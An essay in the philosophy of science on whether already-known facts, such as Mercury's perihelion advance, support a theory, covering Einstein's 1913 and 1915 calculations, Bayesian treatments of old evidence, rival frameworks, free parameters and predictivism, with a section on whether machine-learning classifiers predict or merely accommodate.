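In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, a forerunner of general relativity. That June Einstein's friend Michele Besso visited him in Zurich, and they calculated what the theory implied for Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. Janssen and Renn (2021) transcribe and explain the key pages in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. Einstein worked out the Sun's gravitational field by successive approximations. Besso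 then derived an equation relating the planet's direction from the Sun to its distance, and Einstein used it to find the angle between the nearest and farthest points of the orbit. If the perihelion stood still, this angle would be exactly half a turn, so any excess is the perihelion's advance in half a revolution.

Einstein got 1,821 arcseconds a century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets combined, and wrote "independently checked" next to it. He had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and the formula contains the square of its mass, so the result was a hundred times too large. The theory really gives 18 arcseconds. The two men looked for the missing 25 or so in other effects, such as the Sun's rotation, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and went on working on the theory.

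He abandoned it in the autumn of 1915, published new equations in November, and presented his calculation for Mercury to the Prussian Academy on 18 November. The method was largely that of 1913. If r is the planet's distance from the Sun, x is 1/r and φ is the planet's direction, then

(dx/dφ)² = 2A/B² + (α/B²)x − x² + αx³

where A and B are constants of the orbit and α is a length that depends on the Sun's mass, about 2.95 kilometres. Newton's equation is the same without the last term. This term moves the perihelion forward in each revolution by

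3πα / (a(1 − e²))

radians, where a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206, so the advance is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, which brings the total to 43. The *Entwurf* formula has 1.25π in place of 3π and therefore gives 5/12 as much, or 18.

Nobody could have tuned the formula to give 43 arcseconds per century, because the Sun's mass and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit come from other observations. The paper included a hypothesis about matter that Einstein soon discarded, but he noted that the calculation didn't depend on it.

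Mercury may still have influenced his choice of equations. On 28 November Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the 18 arcseconds were one of his reasons for dropping the *Entwurf* theory. Historians disagree about how much they mattered. Weinstein quotes Janssen's earlier view that a problem with rotation was decisive. Einstein wanted a rotating observer to be able to treat the forces she feels as gravity, which requires the field in her rotating frame to satisfy the theory's equations. Because of mistakes in his 1913 calculation, he believed until September 1915 that it did. Weinstein thinks that Einstein never separated this problem from Mercury. He had used the same approximation for both, and on 30 September he told the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that his Mercury result had the same fault.

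Even if Weinstein is right, Mercury only helped persuade Einstein to abandon the old theory, and there was another way to reach the new one. In 1912, before the calculation with Besso, Einstein had already written down the mathematical expression that he used in his first paper of November 1915. He had dropped it because he couldn't derive Newton's law from it. He then defended the *Entwurf* theory for two years although it gave the wrong answer for Mercury, so he can't have required a theory to get Mercury right before he endorsed it.

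The verdict on Mercury depends on the notion of novelty:

| Notion | Was Mercury's advance novel for general relativity? |
|---|---|
| Temporal novelty | No. Astronomers had known about it for over fifty years. |
| Gardner's test | No. Einstein knew about it by 1907. |
| Problem-novelty | No. He hoped to explain it from 1907 and tried to in 1913. |
| Use-novelty | Mostly. He fitted nothing to it, but it counted against the earlier theory. |
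| Essential use-novelty | Yes. He could reach the equations without it. |
| Leplin's independence condition | Yes, unless Healey's objection succeeds. |
| Endorsement novelty | Mostly. He published the new equations on 4 and 11 November, before he presented the Mercury result. |

Healey's objection has some force here, because either rotation or Mercury would have been a reason to drop the *Entwurf* theory. Problem-novelty looks like the wrong test. According to *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012), Einstein told Besso that general covariance (equations that keep the same form in all coordinate systems) and Mercury's perihelion were his wildest dreams come true. Although he had wanted the result for years, he could not adjust the theory's value of 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury is also the standard example of the problem of old evidence, a separate puzzle about how a fact that is already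 certain can make a theory more probable.

### New instances of an old pattern

Some facts fall between used and not used. An astronomer in Ptolemy's tradition could fit an epicycle to Mars's past retrograde motion and then forecast when Mars would next move backwards. Nobody had used that next occasion to build the system, since it hadn't happened yet, but it would repeat a pattern that astronomers had certainly used.

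Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, study this with an image classifier. They trained a neural network on small patches of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital to recognise breast cancer that had spread. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that the network rates a random cancerous patch as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.98 on slides from the same hospital that they had kept out of training, and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from another hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

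Machine-learning researchers call all of these answers predictions. Pizzochero and Ratti disagree, because training selects a model based on the patterns in its data rather than on individual images. In the ideal case, an unseen patch from the first hospital contains only patterns used in training, so they classify a correct answer on it as an accommodation. A patch from the second hospital shares the patterns that mark cancer but has unfamiliar staining, so a correct answer on it is part accommodation and part prediction.

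They measure the degree using the network's internal representation of images, in which patches that the network treats alike lie close together. They take the average distance from a new patch to its *k* nearest training patches and divide it by √2, which gives a prediction score between 0 (the patch coincides with training patches) and 1 (it has nothing in common with them). With *k* = 10, the median score for correctly classified patches from the second hospital was 0.11, and the highest was 0.36. The median for wrongly classified patches was 0.19, so the network's errors tended to be on patches with higher scores, where a correct classification would have been more like a prediction.

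They got similar results with ESM-2, a much larger model that Meta trained on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that a database had added in 2026, hid 15 per cent of each sequence, and had the model fill the gaps. The median score for correct answers was 0.17. Although the database entries were new, the model had been trained on many similar proteins.

The score is a rough guide at best. With *k* = 1,000, the median for correct answers was 0.18 at the first hospital and 0.19 at the second, so the score hardly separates the two cases the argument distinguishes. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as further evidence that the answers for the second hospital are mostly accommodations. But the network determines the distances, and if it has learned to ignore staining, it will place differently stained patches close together no matter how unfamiliar the staining is.

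They also consider the objection that, on their view, general relativity only accommodated the bending of starlight, because Einstein already had plenty of data about gravity. They answer that principles such as general covariance, which did not come from those data, also constrained his choice of theory. The same answer works for the precession of Mercury's orbit. By contrast, an ordinary machine-learning model has only generic constraints, and nearly everything it implies about a new input comes from patterns in its training data.

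For Alai, a fact has *functional novelty* if the theorist didn't need it to build the theory, if it was improbable beforehand, and if it differs in kind from the data that went into the theory. The last two conditions come in degrees. Mars's next retrograde motion and the unseen patches from the first hospital differ little in kind from the data used. Mercury's extra advance differs more, because it departs from Newton's law, which Einstein required his theory to reproduce approximately. The bending of light differs even more, because it isn't a fact about a planet's orbit.

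People will disagree about which facts differ in kind. Carrier suggests treating a lawlike relation between two measured quantities as one fact, so measuring the same relation again doesn't produce a second fact. Under that rule, a thousand more patches from the same hospital don't add a new kind of fact.

### What to look for

If everyone has always known about a property, the builders of a framework knew about it too, so earlier versions of the framework are better evidence of whether they used it. If its supporters kept a version that lacked the property, they weren't selecting for it. Einstein, for example, kept a theory that gave 18 arcseconds per century for the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, when the observed value was about 43. If supporters discarded every version as soon as someone noticed that the property was missing, they probably were selecting for it.

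Dated drafts and notebooks can show that a premise was in place before anyone connected it with the property. Letters are good evidence of what people hoped to explain, but someone can hope to explain a property without using it to build the framework. If many people built the framework, the founder's papers are not enough, because a colleague may have added the crucial premise later to get the property.

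Published papers often leave out which properties were used to build a framework. Einstein's paper on Mercury mentions neither Besso nor their 1913 calculation. On the day he submitted it, Einstein told the mathematician David Hilbert that he had derived the result without any guiding hypotheses. Hilbert congratulated him on how fast he could calculate, not knowing that Einstein had done much of the work two years earlier. The manuscript of the 1913 calculation survives because Besso had it. Janssen and Renn think Einstein would almost certainly have thrown it away, and the editors of his papers only obtained a copy in the late 1980s. So a record with no sign that anyone used a property is only weak evidence that nobody did.

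When the documents are missing or ambiguous, supporters can still try to derive the framework without using the property. They should justify each core premise with a reason that would make sense to somebody who had never heard of the property. For general relativity, the reasons include general covariance, the conservation of energy and momentum, and agreement with Newton's law where gravity is weak. None of these refers to Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds. Such reasons are easier to find when supporters already know which premises they need, so the reasons are stronger evidence if someone gave them before the property was at issue. If supporters can justify every premise except the one that produces the property, then they needed the property to get the framework, even if its builders remember otherwise.

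## Measuring how much a known property supports the framework

Suppose the core of a framework entails the property, and nobody needed the property to build the framework. The next step is to work out how much more probable the property makes the framework. Bayes' rule can be used for this, but as usually applied, it gives no weight to a fact everybody already knows.

### Glymour's problem of old evidence

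Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' rule as they learn more. On their usual definition, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued, in a chapter called "Why I Am Not a Bayesian", that no fact we are certain of can meet this definition. For a single hypothesis, Bayes' rule is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

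If we are certain of E, then P(E) = 1. But P(E) is a weighted average of P(E given H) and P(E given not-H). Neither of these can exceed 1, so their average is 1 only if both of them are. The rule then reduces to

P(H given E) = P(H).

E makes no difference to H, whatever H is. Yet scientists have long argued from facts they already knew. Glymour's examples include Copernicus, who relied on observations going back millennia, and Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had established.

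Saying that we are never completely certain of anything doesn't help much. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (Nathan, 2008) quotes the philosopher Christensen's reply that the support evidence gives shrinks towards nothing as we approach certainty about it. For example, if H entails E, P(H) is 0.2 and P(E) is 0.99, then becoming certain of E raises P(H) only to 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202.

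Nathan thinks the theory gives the right answer, because we revised our beliefs when we first learned E and revising them again would count it twice. This reasoning works only for hypotheses we already had in mind when we learned E. Nathan treats hypotheses that somebody thought of later as a separate problem. Frameworks that are said to predict a familiar property are usually of this later kind.

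The problem also comes up with our own existence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) discusses Carter's argument that our existence can't favour any hypothesis, because we already know that we exist and so our existence has a probability of 1 on every hypothesis. Some philosophers make the same objection to inferring many universes from the fact that ours is suited to life. The paper rejects this reasoning with Juhl's counterexample that our existence is surely evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago.

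### Setting the knowledge aside

In 1984 the philosopher Colin Howson suggested using the probabilities we would have had if we hadn't known E. The woman in the dark kitchen can do this even after she has seen her neighbour's windows and is certain they are dark. She can still say that if a fuse had blown in her own house, those windows would have been dark only one evening in five.

It is less clear what to do when E is more deeply embedded in what we know. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that there may be no particular degree of belief a person would have had in H without knowing E. For example, nobody might have thought of H without knowing E, or knowing E might once have saved the person's life, so that without it she would now have no beliefs. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) reject the proposal because of these objections.

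Howson eventually rejected it too. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) explains that a Bayesian who defines probabilities as her actual beliefs can't use a different set whenever the actual ones are inconvenient. He concluded that probabilities should not be anyone's beliefs. In the older "objective" version of Bayesianism, P(E given H and C) is a relation between statements. It measures how strongly H and a specified body of background information, C, together lead us to expect E. The probability is 1 if H and C entail E, and if they give E some statistical chance, it equals that chance. C leaves out E, so the probability doesn't depend on whether anyone knows E.

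Howson applies this to general relativity and the advance of Mercury's perihelion. Together with the background information, general relativity in effect entails the observed advance, while the only serious rival at the time made it extremely improbable. The likelihood ratio is therefore very large.

This seems to me the most useful answer in practice, but we still have to decide what belongs in C. We can leave retrograde motion out of C and keep the rest of astronomy, but if we leave out our own existence, we also have to leave out everything that implies it, and it is hard to say what remains.

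### Treating the entailment as the new evidence

Another answer is that we learned something new when we discovered that H entails E. Daniel Garber developed this idea in 1983 from a suggestion by Glymour. Standard Bayesians give every logical truth a probability of 1, as though we knew all the consequences of our beliefs, so on their view nobody could learn that H entails E. Garber dropped this assumption. He proved that even when P(E) = 1, there are always consistent probabilities on which learning "H entails E" raises the probability of H.

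That only shows that such probabilities exist, not that reasonable people have them. Richard Jeffrey added conditions that guarantee the rise. The crucial one is that learning that H settles whether E is true must not make H less probable. Jan Sprenger objected in 2015 that this confuses being worth pursuing with being probable. Precise theories are worth pursuing because we can test them, but they rule out more possibilities, which if anything makes them less probable. John Earman suggested assuming instead that H is more probable if it entails E than if it has no bearing on E. Sprenger thought this came close to assuming the conclusion.

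Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson brought in rival theories in 2015. They considered whether H adequately explains E and whether H's best competitor does, and they proposed four conditions:

1. H is more probable if only H explains E than if neither theory does.
2. H is more probable if only H explains E than if only the competitor does.
3. H is more probable if both explain E than if only the competitor does.
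4. H is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

Together these ensure that learning that H explains E makes H more probable. Eva and Hartmann noticed a gap, however. The conditions don't guarantee that H gains if we learn that it explains E and its competitor doesn't. The following probabilities satisfy all four conditions:

| Which theory explains E? | Probability of this case | Probability of H in this case |
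|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Only H | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Only the competitor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The overall probability of H is 0.71. Learning that H explains E raises it to 0.85, but learning that H is the only theory that does lowers it to 0.5, which makes no sense. Eva and Hartmann rule out such cases by requiring H to be equally probable whether both theories explain E or neither does.

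They prefer a simpler account, though, which uses only the statement A, "H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E". It assumes that H is more probable if A is true than if A is false. Whenever we become more confident of A, we should become more confident of H. Suppose H has a probability of 0.6 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. If the probability of A goes from 0.2 to 0.7, then H goes from

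0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20

to

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45.

We can be certain of E throughout.

*Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that Hartmann and Fitelson's solution and a related one by Sprenger are "either unsound or under-motivated". Howson makes a more basic objection, that physicists think Mercury's motion itself supports general relativity, while on Garber's account the support comes from the logical fact that the theory entails the motion. Discovering the entailment may well have made physicists more confident, but Howson points out that a drug could do that too without being evidence.

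The comparison is a little unfair, because discovering the entailment tells us that P(E given H) is 1, which we need to know before we can work out what E supports. But Garber's approach has an odd result for a theory that someone designed to entail E. The designer knew about the entailment from the start, while her readers learn about it from her paper, so the same fact would support the theory for them but not for her.

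### Denying that there is a problem

Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, think that Glymour misunderstood how Bayesians reason. They say he looked at one hypothesis on its own, when the point is usually to compare hypotheses, and that he misread P(E given T), which is how likely E *would be* if T were true. For example, even if we know that John won a lottery, we can still say that he would have been very unlikely to win if the lottery was fair.

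Medical tests work the same way. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 99 per cent of those who have it but also gives a positive result in 5 per cent of those who don't. A positive result then has a probability of

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.059,

and a patient who gets one has about a 17 per cent chance of having the disease. Nobody changes 0.059 to 1 after reading the result.

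Mortera and Thompson are right about how people use Bayes' rule, but Glymour was criticising the view that these probabilities are our current degrees of belief. Someone who reads P(E given T) as they do has given up that view, at least for this calculation, and is close to Howson's later position.

Their main example is a murder case in which all the initial evidence was old by the time anybody offered a theory. A man had been stabbed in a park, and police saw the defendant running away with the victim's blood on his clothes. The prosecution said he was the killer. The defence said he was a witness whom the victim had stumbled against. Mortera and Thompson started with a probability of 0.5 for each theory and estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be on each of them:

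| Evidence | If he was the killer | If he was a witness | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he was the killer, so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% |
| He had the victim's blood on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 58% |
| Nobody else was seen nearby | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 93% |
| He refused to answer questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 97% |

The blood hardly changes the probability of guilt, because the defence's theory explains it almost as well as the prosecution's does. Similarly, a known property can give little support to a framework that explains it perfectly, if rival frameworks explain it almost as well.

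### Comparing the framework with its rivals

The choice of rivals affects how much support we find. Suppose H and a rival R1 both entail E, while another rival, R2, gives E a probability of 0.1. Without E, their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total probability of E is

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55,

and dividing each theory's contribution by this total gives its new probability:

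| Theory | Probability without E | Probability of E on the theory | Probability with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| R1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.55 |
| R2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

E raises the probability of H from 0.2 to about 0.36. But R1's probability rises in the same proportion, so the odds of H against R1 stay at 2 to 3. All the probability H gains comes from R2.

If the property E is familiar, researchers may have rejected theories like R2 long ago because they couldn't explain it. Suppose they did, and only H and R1 are left, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. These probabilities already reflect E, so offering E as a further reason to believe H counts it twice.

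Some philosophers have made the lack of a rival explanation part of what it means for a fact to be novel. In 1974 Alan Musgrave proposed that a consequence of a theory is a novel prediction only if the best available rival doesn't also have it. Leplin imposed a similar *uniqueness condition*, in addition to the independence condition, which concerns how someone could reach the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the uniqueness condition requires the theory to explain and predict some general pattern that the observation illustrates. When the theory first does so, no alternative theory may give a viable reason to expect instances of that pattern.

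Leplin wanted to argue from a theory's novel successes to its truth. If two incompatible theories both entail E, truth can't explain both successes, so at least one is due to chance. But if chance can explain one success, it can explain the other.

Critics, including the philosophers Sarkar and Ladyman, replied that the condition arbitrarily favours whichever theory came first. A rival that appears a year later and also explains E is as much a problem for Leplin's argument as one that existed from the start. The argument also leaves out what the theories have in common. Tycho's and Copernicus's systems both entail retrograde motion, and neither does so by chance, since both have the planets circling the Sun.

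Leplin offered his condition only as sufficient for novelty, and it would be too strict as a requirement for any support at all. In the example, E does not favour H over R1, but it favours H over R2 by a factor of 10. Giving a likelihood ratio for each rival is more informative than asking whether E is unique to H.

### What a free parameter costs

A rival framework may be able to fit the property without entailing it. Suppose every version of framework A entails the property, E. Framework B has a free parameter with ten equally likely settings, one of which entails E while the other nine rule it out. Each framework has a probability of 0.5 before we take E into account.

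On A, the probability of E is 1. On B, it is 0.1, because only one of the ten settings gives E. The total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the results are as follows:

| | Without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| B's core | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| B with the fitted setting | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Once B's supporters have chosen the setting that fits, their version entails E just as A does, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. A is still ten times as probable as the fitted version because it was ten times as probable to begin with. B's probability of 0.5 was spread over ten settings, and the one that fits had only 0.05.

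Howson used this point in 1990 to explain why people think that predictions count for more. In his argument, one framework predicts a fact independently, while another has a free parameter set to fit the fact. The two frameworks start out equally probable. The fitted version adds a parameter value to the second framework, so it must be less probable than either framework. Since the first framework and the fitted version both entail the fact, the fitted version remains less probable once the fact is known. Like Keynes, Howson attributes the apparent advantage of prediction to unequal prior probabilities, and he adds a reason why fitted theories so often have low priors.

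The argument depends on the two frameworks being equally probable at the start. If B's other successes make its core ten times as probable as A, they make up for its free parameter, and A and B's fitted version are equally probable both before and after we take E into account.

The cost also depends on how many of B's settings give E, not just on whether B has a parameter:

| Settings of B that entail E | Likelihood ratio of A to B | A with E | B's core with E |
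|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If nine out of ten of B's settings give E, supporters of A are right that only A's core forces E, but this is barely a reason to prefer A. The settings also don't have to be equally likely. If only one setting in ten gives E, but B's supporters had good grounds to expect that setting, it should have more than a tenth of B's probability. If other data have already fixed the parameter at that setting, B entails E too, and E gives no further reason to prefer A.

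B's supporters might avoid the penalty by writing the fitted setting into the core and calling the result a new framework. Every version of the new framework would entail E, but its probability before considering E would still be 0.05. A may have a similar problem. If its builders considered ten possible cores and kept the only one that entails E, they fitted A to E by choosing its core, even though A has no free parameter. Giving A a prior of 0.5 would ignore that choice. Entailing the property in every version supports a framework only if there was some other reason to take its core seriously.

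### Fitted data can still support a theory

The null support thesis is the extreme view that accommodated data never support a theory. Ronald Giere defended it in 1984, arguing that such data "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson replied that this confuses an experiment with its result. The experiment could have turned out differently, and a different result might well have contradicted the hypothesis the scientist actually proposed.

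In Howson's counterexample, an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets black 620 times. She then proposes that between 59 and 65 per cent of the tickets are black. She built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet by ordinary statistical standards the data support it very well. They do so because we already have good reason to accept the background theory that every draw has the same chance of being black.

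The null support thesis is also false of B's fitted version, since E raises its probability from 0.05 to about 0.09. The thesis seems plausible because E lowers the probability of B's core from 0.5 to 0.09, but this fall depends on the rival. If B's only rival were not A but a framework that gives E a probability of 0.1, E would leave B's core at 0.5 and raise the fitted version from 0.05 to 0.5. In Worrall's terms, E would then give the fitted version only conditional support.

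So someone who says that a known property "supports B" needs to say whether they mean the core or the fitted version.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody can say exactly how probable general relativity was in 1915, or how likely each setting of a framework's parameter is. Howson thinks this matters less when the likelihood ratio is large. The following table shows how A's final probability depends on its prior when B is the only rival:

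| A's probability without E | With E, if the ratio is 10 | With E, if the ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

People with any of these priors end up thinking that A is probably true if the ratio is 10, but they still disagree about that if the ratio is 2.

But a large likelihood ratio isn't enough by itself to make a hypothesis credible. In a variant of one of Howson's examples, someone tosses a coin 100 times and writes down the exact sequence. If the coin is fair, that sequence had a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. The hypothesis that this sequence occurred *and* that the Moon is mostly green cheese entails the sequence, so the likelihood ratio favours it enormously, but nobody should believe it. The statistician I. J. Good made the same point about the Schrödinger equation in quantum mechanics. The evidence for the equation is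 so strong that its prior probability hardly seems to matter, but we still have to assume that the prior wasn't too low, and Good suggested 10⁻⁵⁰ as the threshold.

The likelihood ratio may also be a guess. If B's supporters think the setting that gives E has half of B's probability and its critics think it has a twentieth, the ratio of A to B is between 2 and 20. Reporting that range is better than picking a number in the middle. The ratio can also depend on how the rival is described. Mortera and Thompson cite an estimate by Jefferys and Berger (1992) that Mercury's motion favours general relativity over Newton's theory by about 30 to 1. A strictly Newtonian calculation with no extra matter should do far worse, since the observed excess was nine times its stated error. A ratio of only 30 would make more sense if the Newtonian calculation had some freedom to fit the excess, for example by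 adding an unseen planet.

If H and a rival both entail E, we don't have to guess, because their likelihood ratio is 1.

### When some rivals are unknown

To work out P(E given not-H), we have to consider every way H could be false, including theories nobody has thought of. Howson avoids this for general relativity by using its one serious rival to approximate all the alternatives. That is reasonable if the other alternatives are improbable, but often we can't tell whether they are.

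Suppose we return to H, R1 and R2, but set aside a probability of 0.2 for unknown theories. The other three shrink in proportion, to 0.16, 0.24 and 0.40. We have no idea how likely E is on the unknown theories, so we try both extremes:

| Theory | Without E | With E, if no unknown theory allows E | With E, if every unknown theory entails E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| R1 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
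| R2 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Unknown theories | 0.20 | 0 | 0.31 |

H's final probability could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.36, but the odds of H against R1 are 2 to 3 in both columns, and the odds of H against R2 are 4 to 1. So we can compare the theories we have even though we can't say how probable any of them is.

When a property is familiar, people rarely propose a theory that doesn't entail it. Most future rivals to H will therefore entail E too, and E won't favour H over those rivals.

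When a new theory appears, we also have to decide how probable it would have been without E, although we may have thought of it only because of E. Jan-Willem Romeijn and Sylvia Wenmackers proposed a way to do this in 2016. They acknowledge that one could call it "reverse-engineering" the priors, and Howson objects that no one who knows E still holds those degrees of belief. At the least, people should set the new theory's prior by the same standard as the old ones, and not make it high because the theory already fits E.

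Supporters sometimes treat the absence of rivals as evidence for a framework. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger analysed this *no-alternatives argument* in 2015. If scientists have tried hard to find another theory with some desirable feature and failed, that can be a reason to believe the one they have. Eva and Hartmann see their account of old evidence as a special case of this argument, in which the desirable feature is explaining E.

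When only one framework explains a property, how much this supports the framework depends on how hard people have looked for other explanations. Before 1915, astronomers knew that Mercury's motion was a problem and had tried to explain it with an unseen planet and with a ring of matter around the Sun. Many familiar properties have never puzzled anyone in that way. If only one framework explains such a property, that may be because nobody has looked for another explanation.

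## Deciding whether the way a theory was built should change the verdict

Suppose two physicists publish the same theory. One worked it out from general principles and noticed afterwards that it entails a well-known fact. The other tried different versions until one entailed the fact. The theory has the same consequences and the same rivals in both cases, so the likelihood ratios are the same. A reader may still wonder whether it matters how each physicist arrived at the theory.

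Strong predictivists think the way a theory was built matters in itself to how we should judge it. Weak predictivists think it matters only if it is a clue to something the person judging the theory hasn't been able to check. Roger White wrote in 2003 that the weak view "is not controversial", and Robin Collins, who argued against the value of prediction in 1994, conceded that knowing a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory's structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the weak view. In the first, theories that predicted their data merely tend to have some good feature. In the second, scientists use prediction as a clue to that feature, and only this version gives anyone a reason to look into a theory's past.

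### Calling coin tosses in advance

Patrick Maher's 1988 paper contains the best-known argument for considering how a theory was built. Someone tosses a coin 99 times, and the results show no apparent order. One man watches, then repeats the results and predicts heads on the 100th toss. Another man writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both men now have the same theory about the 100 tosses, supported by the same evidence. Yet most people would bet on heads only if they had heard the prediction from the second man.

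Maher's explanation is that the second man probably has a reliable method, even if we have no idea what it is. Suppose one person in a million has a perfect method and everyone else guesses. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with a probability of (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 in 10³⁰. The odds that the second man has a method are therefore about

(1/1,000,000) / (1/2)⁹⁹ = 6 × 10²³ to 1,

and heads is practically certain. The first man would have read back the results correctly with or without a method. The probability that he has one stays at one in a million, and the probability of heads stays a hair above 1/2.

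Maher first assumed that every method is either perfect or no better than guessing, but he showed in 1990 that the result also holds when methods can have any degree of reliability. The argument requires that we not already know how reliable the method is. Dellsén points out that if we knew a theory came from a completely random process, we would learn nothing about the method from the theory's success.

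Marc Lange replied in 2001 by making the tosses alternate between tails and heads. One man calls the first 99 in advance, the other watches them, and both say that the pattern will continue. In this case we trust the two men about equally. Lange concludes that the difference in Maher's story didn't come from prediction as such. A disorderly run of tosses looks like an arbitrary conjunction, so confirming the first 99 claims gives no support to the last. When someone calls all 99 in advance, we begin to suspect that something we haven't noticed ties them together. When the tosses alternate, we can see the pattern that connects them without anyone having predicted it.

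Lange thinks scientists who fit their theories to known facts tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions. His example is Hendrik Lorentz, whose theory of electricity and magnetism assumed that light travels through a medium called the ether. When optical experiments failed to detect any motion through the ether, Lorentz added the hypothesis that moving bodies contract. Evidence for the contraction didn't support the rest of his theory, or vice versa. Lange believes this is essentially why Einstein rejected the hypothesis as ad hoc.

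The alternating tosses do less damage to Maher's argument than they seem to. The pattern is itself a method that anyone can see and use, and a weak predictivist should expect the history to stop mattering when the method is in plain view. A bigger limitation is that the second man's success consists of 99 separate hits, while a framework that entails a known property may have only one. Suppose the framework's builders had a 1/10 chance of using a reliable method, and an unreliable one would have led to the property a quarter of the time. If they didn't use the property, their success raises the probability that their method is reliable to

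0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.31.

The number of people guessing also matters. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62 per cent. Syrjänen raises a similar problem for science as a whole, arguing that a successful prediction is an unreliable sign of truth because so many theorists have competed for so long.

### Aiming at the truth

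Whether a theory entails a fact is a matter of logic, so nobody's intentions can explain why it does. We can explain only why the theorist picked a theory with that consequence. This is an objection to an argument people sometimes give for the view that a theory gains more support from facts it predicts than from facts it was built to fit. They say that if the theorist built the theory to fit the facts, that explains the fit, and otherwise only the theory's truth can explain it.

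White starts from this point and considers two explanations for why a theory entails a known fact. The theorist may have designed the theory to entail it, or the way she chose the theory may have given her a good chance of arriving at the truth. He compares theorists to archers. An archer who hits the bullseye probably aims well, unless he painted the target around the arrow afterwards. Similarly, the theory's success is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories reliably leads to the truth, unless she designed the theory to have that success.

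So far this is close to Maher's argument, but White thinks it also applies to a reader who knows all the evidence the theorist had. A scientist's choice of theory depends on her senses, her instruments and her principles for weighing evidence. Even a reader who has all her evidence can't see directly how reliable these are. Each success the theory wasn't designed to achieve gives him another reason to trust them, and so to trust the theory.

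However, scientists share most of their instruments and standards of evidence. If a success shows that these are reliable, it also supports any rival theory chosen by the same means, so it gives us no reason to prefer one theory to the other. White's argument works better when a theorist relied on a principle that her rivals didn't use. If Einstein's demand for general covariance led him to the right value for Mercury, that is some evidence for the principle as well as for the theory.

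Designing a theory to fit a fact doesn't count against the theory's truth. Jarrett Leplin argued that once we know a theorist built her theory to fit, we don't need its truth to explain the fit. Dellsén objects that the theory's design and its truth aren't competing explanations, because she may have built it to fit and also been right.

### Fudging

Peter Lipton argues that a theorist who has to fit a known fact, and has no natural way of doing so, may settle for something contrived, as some chemists did when they gave phlogiston a negative weight. If she doesn't use the fact, she has no reason to distort her theory to fit it.

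Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory is contrived, especially when it is their own. He is replying to the objection that readers can see whether a theory is contrived, and hold that against it, without asking about its origins. A scientist who has struggled for years to make her theory entail a fact may find the result natural, while her colleagues find it forced. Lipton therefore distinguishes the support she thinks her theory has from the support it really has. If we know that she had to accommodate the fact, we have reason to think the two may differ.

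This is a good reason for theorists to distrust their own sense of what is natural, but a weaker reason for readers to distrust a theory that hostile critics have already examined, since people who favour a rival are usually quick to spot a contrivance. David Harker takes a similar view of explanatory power. According to Douglas and Magnus, he thinks prediction is a fallible sign of explanatory power and becomes superfluous once we can assess that power directly.

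### Overfitting and the Akaike score

Statisticians can measure overfitting, which is very like fudging. Suppose an engineer records the length of a metal bar at different temperatures. Her measurements contain small errors, so they don't lie exactly on the true curve. She could still find a curve that passes through all of them, because, as Votsis points out in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, one can always deal with a stray data point by adding a term to the equation. But that curve would follow the errors as well as the pattern, so it would probably predict her next measurements badly.

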